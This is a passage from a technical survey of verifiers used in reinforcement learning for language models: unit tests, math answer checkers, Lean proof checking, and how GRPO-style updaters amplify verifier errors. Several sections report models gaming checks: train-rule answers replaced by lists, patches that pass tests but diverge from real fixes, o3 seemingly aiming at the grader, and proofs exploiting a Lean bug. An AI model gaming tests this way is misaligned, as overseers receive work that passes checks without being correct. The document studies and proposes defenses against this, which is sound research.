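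An ensemble is probably most useful when a project has several judges of similar quality and no labels to show which is best. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that three or four models from different developers were enough to get the full benefit when selecting answers, but that a vote didn't beat the strongest model when the models were very unequal. If labels show that one judge is clearly better, using it alone takes less compute and may be more accurate.

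## Code execution, unit tests and proof checkers as oracles

Programs make different mistakes from language models, and in mathematics and coding a program is often the only verifier used in training. Chojecki groups unit tests and proof checkers with the rules of a game as verifiers with almost no noise. In a corollary for such oracles, Chojecki sets σ_V² to zero in the variance inequality and concludes that a safe step always exists, however noisy the generator, provided ρ is positive. Running a program doesn't guarantee a positive ρ.

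### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The training software extracts the code from the response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and file access. It calls the function on each test input and compares the output with the expected output. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Plesner and colleagues instead set the reward to the share of tests passed, and gave 0 for code that failed to run and −0.25 for a response without a properly marked code block.

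Scoring each program by the share of tests it passes lets the model learn even when no program in a group passes them all, because a program that passes four of five tests scores higher than one that passes two. All-or-nothing scoring would give every program in that group 0 and cause no update. But partial credit also rewards wrong programs, and it gives them high scores when most of the tests are easy.

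An answer checker for mathematics may compare the model's result with the answer key first as text, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and then as algebraic expressions.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The generator receives a formal statement and writes its proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof. The software must also reject proofs that assume new axioms or contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

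### Repeatable and correct

A verifier is repeatable if it always gives the same answer the same score, and correct if that score matches what the designer wanted. Suppose a function that should return the largest number in a list has three tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 3, [4, 9] should give 9, and [5] should give 5. A program that returns the last number in the list passes all three every time, so the tests are repeatable but not correct.

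If 30% of the model's programs are right, 30% return the last number and 40% fail a test, then FPR is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and J is 0.57. If someone then adds a faulty fourth test that expects 3 for the list [2, 7, 3], every right program fails it, while the programs that return the last number pass. FNR rises to 1 and J falls to −0.43, so the average update makes right programs less likely, even though the verifier noise is still zero.

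A low but positive ρ also reduces the guaranteed gain. In the worked example of the variance inequality, the guaranteed gain from a noiseless verifier with ρ = 0.2 is less than a tenth of that from one noisy judge with ρ = 1.

Programs aren't perfectly repeatable either. A slow comparison may finish on an idle machine but hit its time limit on a busy one, and an update to a software library can change a verdict. These failures are minor compared with errors that recur on every run.

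### How many tests are enough

Suppose that correct programs pass every test, and that an incorrect program passes each test with probability 0.5, independently of the others. An incorrect program then passes all n tests with probability 0.5ⁿ. If only programs that pass every test are rewarded, the false positive rate is about 3% with five tests and 0.1% with ten. If the reward is the share of tests passed, incorrect programs score 0.5 on average, and adding tests only reduces the spread around that average.

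Real tests are not independent in this way, because some wrong programs are much closer to correct than others. If half of the wrong programs pass 5% of possible tests and the other half pass 95%, the average pass rate is still 50%, but the false positive rate falls far more slowly as tests are added.

| Number of tests | FPR if every wrong program passes 50% of tests | FPR if half pass 5% and half pass 95% |
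|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.3% |

Almost all the wrong programs that pass the tests are of the 95% kind. Training makes these programs more common, which raises the false positive rate further even if the tests stay the same.

The table also assumes that the tests are a random sample of possible inputs. A person who writes ten tests may overlook the same case in all of them. If every list in the suite is in ascending order, the last-number program passes every test, whether there are three or a thousand. Coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem, because the last-number program has only one line and a single test covers it. Coverage can show that some code has never run, but not whether the output was right or whether the program lacks a case it needs.

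### Answer checkers mostly reject too much

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how answer checkers treat equivalent answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently. Any rejection is therefore a false negative, and no person has to judge it. The table covers only the kinds of rewrite each checker is supposed to handle.

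| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Text, then number, then algebra (SymPy) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% |

The last two rows are settings of the same library, but they gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites that both were supposed to handle. With the LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so most repairs are simple text cleaning. The checker with algebra crashed or timed out on 12.7% of equivalent answers and accepted the rest. If a training run scores these failures as 0, each one becomes a false negative.

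The same checker consistently produced one kind of false positive because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. If the reference answer was 9,000, it rejected 9,001, but if the reference answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. Overall, it accepted 16% of off-by-one answers, but that average doesn't show the sharp cutoff at 10,000.

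Xin's percentages describe artificial rewrites and don't predict how often a checker rejects a real model's answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on actual mathematics responses, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

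A generator can often learn to avoid this kind of error. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to put its result in the box that Math-Verify looks for. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rejecting a common format only delayed training. Adapting is harder if the checker rejects valid answers of many different forms, so some projects have a small model re-examine the rejected answers.

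### Test suites mostly accept too much

Plesner and colleagues took their Python problems from MBPP, which has about three tests per problem. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more for each. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used both test sets to study how weak tests affect training. Before training, 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

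Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the further tests as the reward. Each version was trained five times, for 400 steps per run. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but on held-out problems the models trained on the further tests did only 0.2 points better (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

The difference may be small partly because weak tests still accept right programs. On a problem with weak tests, J can fall to zero but not below it, whereas the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied made J negative. The false positives also had no common trigger. On the problem with the most persistent ones, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow during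 training.

The result is only partly reassuring. Neither version improved by more than three points on held-out problems, so a loss of 0.7 points, which the interval allows, would be a substantial part of the gain. The models were also small, and a stronger one might find gaps that these could not.

Test suites for larger programs have more serious gaps. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real bug reports from open-source projects and accepts a patch if it passes the project's tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to search for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. One model found such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger model for 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only patches that behaved differently on an input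 mentioned in the bug report.

Wrong patches were less common when models were simply trying to fix the bug. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent, and model reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. The false positive rate measured on ordinary attempts may therefore be much lower than the rate for a generator that has learned to aim for passing the grader's checks, as later versions of o3 seemed to in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

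Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that isn't in the bug report.

### Checking a substitute for the goal

Sometimes a checker has no bugs but tests the wrong property. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applied the rule to the listed trains and compared the results with the correct directions. Several models instead answered with a list of individual trains, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". The checker accepts such a list because it gets every direction right,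 even though it contains no rule.

GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes answered with lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Lists were more common on harder problems. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model with different checkers.

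The second checker renamed the trains before applying the rule. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 becomes train 17, but a list of names doesn't. With the original checker, the gap between the rewards the model earned and those it would have earned under the stricter check grew from the middle of training. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The repair worked because the researchers knew a property that distinguishes every genuine rule from a list, and other tasks may not have such a simple test.

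### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. A program proved that 398 of these identified real faults, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem. Half of the proven faults involved axioms in a single collection, and many problems appear in several variants, so the counts don't give an error rate.

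Many warnings came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A translated statement can therefore look right and mean something else. Other translations leave out a condition or drop part of the question. An early version of one problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so proving it required no knowledge of the intended mathematics.

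These faults affect training in different ways. If a statement is false, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from it, which wastes compute but does no further harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements on which two proving models had scored 0. One model then solved three of them and the other solved two. If a statement is too weak, the model earns a reward for solving an easier problem than the intended one. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found an easy proof.

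The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20, a bug allowed Lean to report success for proofs that the kernel had never properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

### Larger suites, hidden tests and audits

Tests added to strengthen a weak test suite need checking too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional MBPP tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong. In many of the other cases, the new tests were faulty because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. Language models make similar mistakes when they write tests. Rajan found that 61.9% of the model-written tests meant to close gaps in SWE-bench Verified failed on the developers' own fix. Adding them unchecked would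 replace false positives with false negatives. If a trusted solution exists, running each new test on it catches this error.

A model that can see the tests may write a program that recognises the inputs and returns stored outputs. Keeping the tests that determine the reward out of the prompt stops the model from copying the expected outputs from it. But hiding the tests doesn't make them more thorough, and the last-number program would pass the same three tests whether or not the model had seen them.

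An audit before training shows which test suites most need work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed further tests. This share predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

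Such an audit needs a stronger check for comparison, but it only has to run once on a small sample. If the stronger check is too slow for every training step, it could also serve as the occasional oracle that Egashira and colleagues alternated with a flawed verifier. Designers can also test a verifier by giving it answers they know to be wrong, which is how Xin found the off-by-one error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes this kind of testing, known as fuzzing, as a routine step before training.

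Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what is observed during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 whether it is right or wrong. They therefore add a correction based on separate audits of correctness. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase the share of right answers.

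### Training a model to write tests

CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*) trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. For each problem, the model writes several programs and several tests, and the software runs every program on all of these tests and on a separate trusted set. A program counts as correct if it passes every trusted test, and its reward is the number of trusted tests it passes.

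The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates correct programs from incorrect ones. If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass.

| Generated test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 7, 3] should give 7 | 3 | 1 | +4 |
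| [1, 2, 3] should give 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| [2, 7, 3] should give 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A simpler reward for any test that all right programs pass would favour tests so easy that wrong programs pass them as well.

Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a condition on when generated tests help. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes an incorrect one. They assume that right programs pass all correct tests and fail all incorrect ones. A right program then passes a share p of the tests and a wrong one pa + (1 − p)b, and the difference is

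μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

This difference, μ, plays the same role as J. If μ is positive, a right program almost certainly passes more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. With p = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, right programs pass 60% of tests and wrong ones 38%, so μ is 0.22. If only 20% of the tests are correct (p = 0.2), with a and b unchanged, right programs pass 20% and wrong ones 26%. Adding tests then makes the wrong program more likely to get the higher score.

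The proof treats the tests as independent, which is doubtful when one model writes them all. If the model misreads a problem, it may write a wrong program and wrong tests that agree with each other, which raises b. The trusted tests protect against this during training, but not when the model later writes tests for a new problem.

Training on 4,500 problems improved the accuracy of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 5.3%. It improved accuracy by 9.0% when the system generated 16 programs and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. Wang and colleagues also used the trained tester to reward another model and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests. This result matters most for self-training because it suggests that a good tester can extend a limited supply of trusted tests to new problems. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of such methods, points out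 that CURE still relies on reference information even though it needs no reference programs, because it uses trusted tests to decide which programs are right.

Later methods keep some trusted information and change what they reward. UTRL, which *RM -RF* (2026) describes, trains two models against each other: one writes programs and the other writes tests to catch their bugs. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *ExecCritic* (2026) applies the idea to bug reports in full software projects and rewards tests that tell correct patches from incorrect ones. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) rewards a test for how much its results reveal about which programs are right. It also discards a test if the same programs pass it as pass another test. This directly addresses the lack of independence, because tests that all fail the same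 programs provide no more information than one of them.

### Reviewing formal statements

For proof checkers, the equivalent repair is to check the statements before training on them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running automatic checks for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and arithmetic traps, then having a language model compare each formal statement with the original problem, and leaving the final decision to a person. The language model is mainly useful as a filter, because on a set of 92 problems chosen for known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors but only 24% of its warnings were right. It was much better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than mistranslations that take deeper understanding to spot.

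They also recommend using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms each proof depends on, and banning shortcuts that rely on software beyond the kernel. These measures apply to the whole training run, so they take far less work than reviewing thousands of statements one by one.

### Where the oracle is the goal

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 system, is the most favourable case for an oracle. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search used both to look ahead and choose a better move. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game. Winning under the rules is the whole goal, so the final score is correct by definition as well as repeatable.

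DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar approach to mathematics, with Lean in place of the rules of a game. It trained on many problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mistranslated problems can still be useful practice, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof. Accurate translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question, and people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

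Researchers also use such systems on research problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a project that combined ChatGPT with Aristotle and translated solutions to about ten of Erdős's problems into Lean, with little human help. Such systems also exposed mistakes in formal statements, such as a version of Problem 480 that required the wrong variable to be nonzero. Experts can closely read the formal statement of a single well-known problem, however long its proof is, but a training set may contain many thousands of statements that nobody has read.

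### Where no oracle exists

Most tasks people give language models have no such checker. No program can decide whether an essay is persuasive, whether medical advice suits a patient, or whether a research question is worth pursuing. Whether a drug works has a definite answer, but finding it requires a clinical trial, which takes far longer than running a unit test.

Even in programming, tests cover only part of what a user wants. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that rewarding one property, such as running without errors, doesn't establish an improvement in another, such as maintainability. If the request is ambiguous, the tests also enforce one reading of it, and a program that follows another reasonable reading fails. A project can combine tests for correctness with a judge for readability, but the generator can still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses in programs that pass every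 test.

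## Scoring each answer against its group

The updater determines how strongly each score changes the model, whether the score comes from a program or a judge. Many older reinforcement learning methods compare each score with a second network's estimate of how well the model usually does. GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, instead compares the scores of answers to the same question. Most of the noise this removes comes from the generator, although Chojecki lists it among the ways to make a verifier less noisy.

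### From scores to advantages

Suppose the model samples G answers to a question and the verifier gives them scores r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. In general, if k of G answers score 1 and the others 0, an accepted answer gets √((G − k)/k) and a rejected one −√(k/(G − k)).

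Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, set out the objective that uses these advantages. For each token, let w be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token contributes

min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps w between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the token has become 20% more likely. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

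### One false positive among eight wrong answers

Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A perfect verifier would have scored all eight 0 and caused no update. The false positive's advantage is about 1.5 times that of a right answer in the group with two right answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, the ratio would be only 1.2.

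Such groups can be common, since a verifier with an FPR of 5% accepts at least one of eight wrong answers 34% of the time. If the errors are random, each answer's advantage averages zero over repeated verdicts, but an answer that the verifier accepts because of a trigger phrase gets +2.65 every time.

Accepted answers to hard questions are also less likely to be right. With the same FPR and no false negatives, 95% of accepted answers are right if the model solves the question half the time, but only 17% are right if it solves it 1% of the time. Methods that give rare successes more weight therefore also give more weight to likely mistakes. In a student project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar point out this weakness in MaxRL, which weights successes by (G − k)/k. A lone accepted answer among eight (k = 1, G = 8) gets a weight of 7, compared with 2.65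 in GRPO.

### What the baseline removes

Each answer contributes its score times a gradient vector, ∇ log π. If the length of this vector is unrelated to the score, the average squared length of the contribution is proportional to the average squared score. With 0/1 scores and a success rate of p, the average squared score is p, and subtracting p as a baseline reduces it to p(1 − p). This lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 at 10%, so the baseline helps little on hard questions.

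The assumption doesn't always hold. In the one-parameter model from the first section, right answers have a gradient of 1 − p and wrong ones −p, so at p = 0.9 the gradients of the rare wrong answers are nine times as long. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 then raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.058. In a large model, the length of the gradient probably depends more on an answer's wording than on whether it is right, but the mean score still may not be the best baseline.

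The baseline also affects only one of the two sources of noise in the variance inequality. In the earlier example, with an FPR of 0.1, an FNR of 0.2 and 60% right answers, the mean score was 0.52. The table splits the average squared score into a part due to differences among the answers and a part due to random verdicts. The first part includes the useful signal, which the baseline doesn't change.

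| | Differences among answers | Random verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.388 | 0.132 | 0.520 |
| Baseline of 0.52 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.250 |

Verifier noise is the difference between an answer's actual score and the average score the verifier would give it. Subtracting the same baseline from both leaves that difference unchanged.

### Leniency that cancels

Comparing answers within a group removes systematic error that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives two right answers 7 and two wrong ones 4. If it added 2 points to every answer on this topic, the scores would be 9, 9, 6 and 6. In both cases, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

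Scoring answers against their group does not remove an error that depends on the answer. If the judge instead adds 3 points to answers with headings, and one wrong answer has headings, the scores are 7, 7, 7 and 4. The wrong answer with headings gets +0.58, the same as the right answers. Leniency also fails to cancel out at the top of the scale, where a judge may give every answer a 10.

Dividing by the standard deviation can even turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If a judge gives four equally good answers 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the last answer were right and the other three wrong. A judge with fine-grained scores therefore needs to score equally good answers consistently, or GRPO will magnify its small fluctuations.

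### How the division re-weights questions

If advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, the average update on a question is ∇p, the direction that raises the model's success rate p fastest. In a very large group, the division changes this to ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Groups of eight limit the bias because no answer's advantage can exceed √7 ≈ 2.65.

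| Success rate | Weight on ∇p, very large groups | Weight on ∇p, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.6 |

Verifier errors weaken this emphasis on hard questions. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors multiply GRPO's average update by J · σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. On a question the model solves half the time, σ and σ̃ are nearly equal, so the update shrinks to 70% of its correct size. On a question it solves 1% of the time, false positives triple the standard deviation, and the update shrinks to 23%. If the updater only subtracts the mean, the update shrinks to 70% on every question.

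### More answers per question

A larger group also reduces noise, simply because it averages over more answers. Chojecki presents this as a benefit of group scoring, in a proposition titled "Group-based verification reduces variance". According to the proposition, the average of Aᵢ · sᵢ over a group, where sᵢ is the gradient vector of answer i, has a verifier variance of at most C · σ²/G. C is an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient vectors, and σ² is the variance of the scores.

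One problem with this argument is that it assumes the scores are independent of the gradient vectors. Because those vectors average to zero, the average of their product with the scores would also be zero, and the model would have nothing to learn. The earlier baseline calculation needed the score to be unrelated only to the vector's length, not to its direction.

The proof also gives a different bound from the one in the proposition, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels σ² and leaves C/G. For 0/1 scores, σ² is at most 1/4, so the proposition's bound is at least four times too small.

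The quantity Chojecki calls verifier variance is the average squared length of the whole gradient estimate, and a perfect verifier would not make the bound any smaller. The factor of 1/G comes from averaging G terms and would appear with any independent scores, normalised or not. The proposition therefore doesn't show that group scoring makes a verifier more reliable.

Sampling more answers per question can't make up for a low J either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports an experiment that trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on school mathematics, added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates, and varied the number of answers per question. The errors still reduced accuracy even with substantially more answers. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction of Rad and colleagues that noise changes only the speed of training, unless even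 the longest runs were too short for accuracy to catch up.

### RLOO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

GRPO includes each answer in its own baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler method, uses the mean of the other answers instead. With two right answers out of eight, a right answer's baseline under RLOO is 1/7 and its advantage is 0.86. A wrong answer's baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is −0.29. Subtracting the full group's mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, exactly 7/8 of the RLOO advantages. The two baselines differ only by this constant factor, which a slightly larger step would offset.

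Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from 2025, still subtracts the group's mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation or by the number of tokens in each answer. In GRPO, dividing by the number of tokens spreads the advantage over the whole answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 and 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that it would get with 100 tokens, so GRPO discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

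DAPO, also from 2025, discards groups in which all the answers get the same score, because these groups would cause no update. It samples more questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. It also raises the upper limit on how much more likely a token can become and adjusts the reward for overlong answers.

| Method | Two of eight accepted | One of eight accepted | All eight rejected |
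|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.86 / −0.29 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 0 |
| Fixed scores | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 |

Discarding uniform groups increases the share of the batch that contains false positives. Suppose the model never solves 55% of the questions, always solves 15%, and gives mixed answers to the other 30%. With a perfect verifier, DAPO keeps only groups from that 30%. If the verifier has an FPR of 5%, DAPO also keeps 34% of the groups from questions the model never solves. These groups make up 38% of the batch, and every accepted answer in them is wrong.

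### Groups with no gradient

If a question has success rate p, the probability that a group of G answers is uniform (all right or all wrong) is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If every question had a success rate of 25%, 32% of groups of four would be uniform. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% in one training run of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All four answers were wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%. The share is higher than 32% because questions vary in difficulty. The formula is convex in p, so a mixture of very hard and very easy questions produces more uniform groups than questions of equal difficulty with the same average success rate.

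At that rate, DAPO would need to generate more than three groups for each one it keeps. Nie and colleagues instead replace group scoring with fixed advantages of +1 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones. Lowering the probability of four wrong answers helps because probabilities sum to 1, so on average, some of the probability they lose goes to right ones. They prove that the average update from all-wrong groups raises the probability that at least one of G answers is right.

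After 200 steps with groups of four, the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 73.8% with fixed advantages, averaged over seven runs, and 28.4% with group scoring. With groups of eight, the averages were 85.8% and 81.7%. On MATH-500, accuracy was higher with group scoring (32.3%) than with fixed advantages (29.3%), although the three runs with fixed advantages ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. Nie and colleagues call the group scoring method DrGRPO, but unlike Dr. GRPO it divides by the standard deviation.

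Differences in reasoning ability probably don't explain the whole gap with groups of four. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test, which used its most likely answer to each question, but 81.4% on a separate test of 200 of the questions, which sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. Training limited answers to 256 tokens, and the checker looked for the result after a particular marker. Fixed advantages may therefore have mainly taught the model to finish in time and in the right format. On the sampled test, which included one trained model from each method, the scores were 93.2% and 85.3%.

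Uniform groups also waste less of the signal than the term "starvation" suggests. Subtracting the group's mean gives an average update of (1 − 1/G) · ∇p on every question, counting the uniform groups as zero. Fixed advantages give 2 · ∇p, which points in the same direction. With mean subtraction, the whole update comes from the mixed groups, and the uniform ones use compute without contributing to it. Fixed advantages can make some use of that compute, but they are noisier on easy questions because they have no baseline adapted to the question.

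A baseline can also draw on earlier batches. Nie and colleagues mention SPO, a method that replaces the group's mean with a running estimate of how often the model solves the question. If that estimate is 20%, four wrong answers each get −0.2, and the updater needs no second answer for comparison.

### Whether group advantages are biased

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the group's mean score with the model's true success rate on a question. Averaged over all groups, the two are equal. But groups whose answers are all right or all wrong cause no update, and leaving them out shifts the average. With a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, 43% of groups are all wrong. The mean in the remaining groups averages 0.18 instead of 0.10, which makes the baseline too high.

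As a result, right answers to hard questions get too small an advantage, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty. In this example, a right answer gets an average advantage of 0.79, but it would get 0.90 if measured against the true success rate. If the success rate is below 1/8, the baseline is too high in every mixed group of eight, because even a single right answer makes the mean 1/8. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the problem. With the true mean and standard deviation, a right answer would get an advantage of 3, but the maximum in a group of eight is 2.65.

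Despite this bias in the advantages of mixed groups, the average update doesn't neglect hard questions. Before any division by the standard deviation, it is 7/8 of the correct update on every question, hard or easy. The right answer's advantage of 0.79 is 7/8 of 0.90. Wrong answers are penalized too much in mixed groups and not at all in all-wrong groups, so their average penalty is also 7/8 of the correct value.

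Yang and colleagues propose tracking the model's accuracy across batches and giving hard questions more weight. They report improvements on five mathematics benchmarks from adding this method to GRPO and its variants. Since the average update treats hard and easy questions alike, the gain may come from the extra emphasis on hard questions rather than from removing a bias. That emphasis is riskier with an unreliable verifier, because accepted answers to hard questions are the least likely to be right.

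### Starting with questions the model is sure about

VI-CuRL, Cai and Sugiyama's method, does the opposite. It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are while the model answers a question, and early in training it keeps only the 20% of questions with the least spread. The share then rises until the model trains on all of them. Selecting the questions needs no verifier, but the training still needs a source of scores.

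Cai and Sugiyama describe this as variance reduction. When the method kept 20% of the questions, the gradient variance among them was 20% to 45% lower than among all questions. However, their formula for the total variance divides the variance among the kept questions by the share kept, since a smaller batch is noisier. Dividing 0.55 to 0.80 by 0.2 gives 2.75 to 4 times the variance of training on all questions, and a further term in the formula increases it more.

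The method still did well, so something else must explain its success. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a majority vote as the verifier, training on all questions reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 0.1%, while VI-CuRL raised it to 34.2%. With known answers as the verifier, the difference was much smaller, at 34.6% against 31.6%. Plausibly, the vote is more often right when the model is confident, so the selection raises J early in training, which would reduce systematic error. VI-CuRL mattered less for the 7-billion-parameter version, which reached 41.8% with the vote without VI-CuRL and 43.4% with it.

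### Correcting scores for known error rates

If a designer knows how often the verifier errs, the scores can be adjusted so that they are correct on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score r with

r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.

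GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale, so a group with two accepted answers still gets +1.73 and −0.58. The correction must therefore also change the divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the standard deviation that the true scores would have by taking the variance of the corrected scores and subtracting the part due to verifier errors.

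They tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with two reward models as verifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected scores, usual divisor | Corrected scores and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from the middle column that correcting the scores alone hurts. By their theory, though, the first two columns use the same advantages, so the 3.7-point difference in the first row is probably chance variation between runs. The full correction gained less than 3.7 points in both rows.

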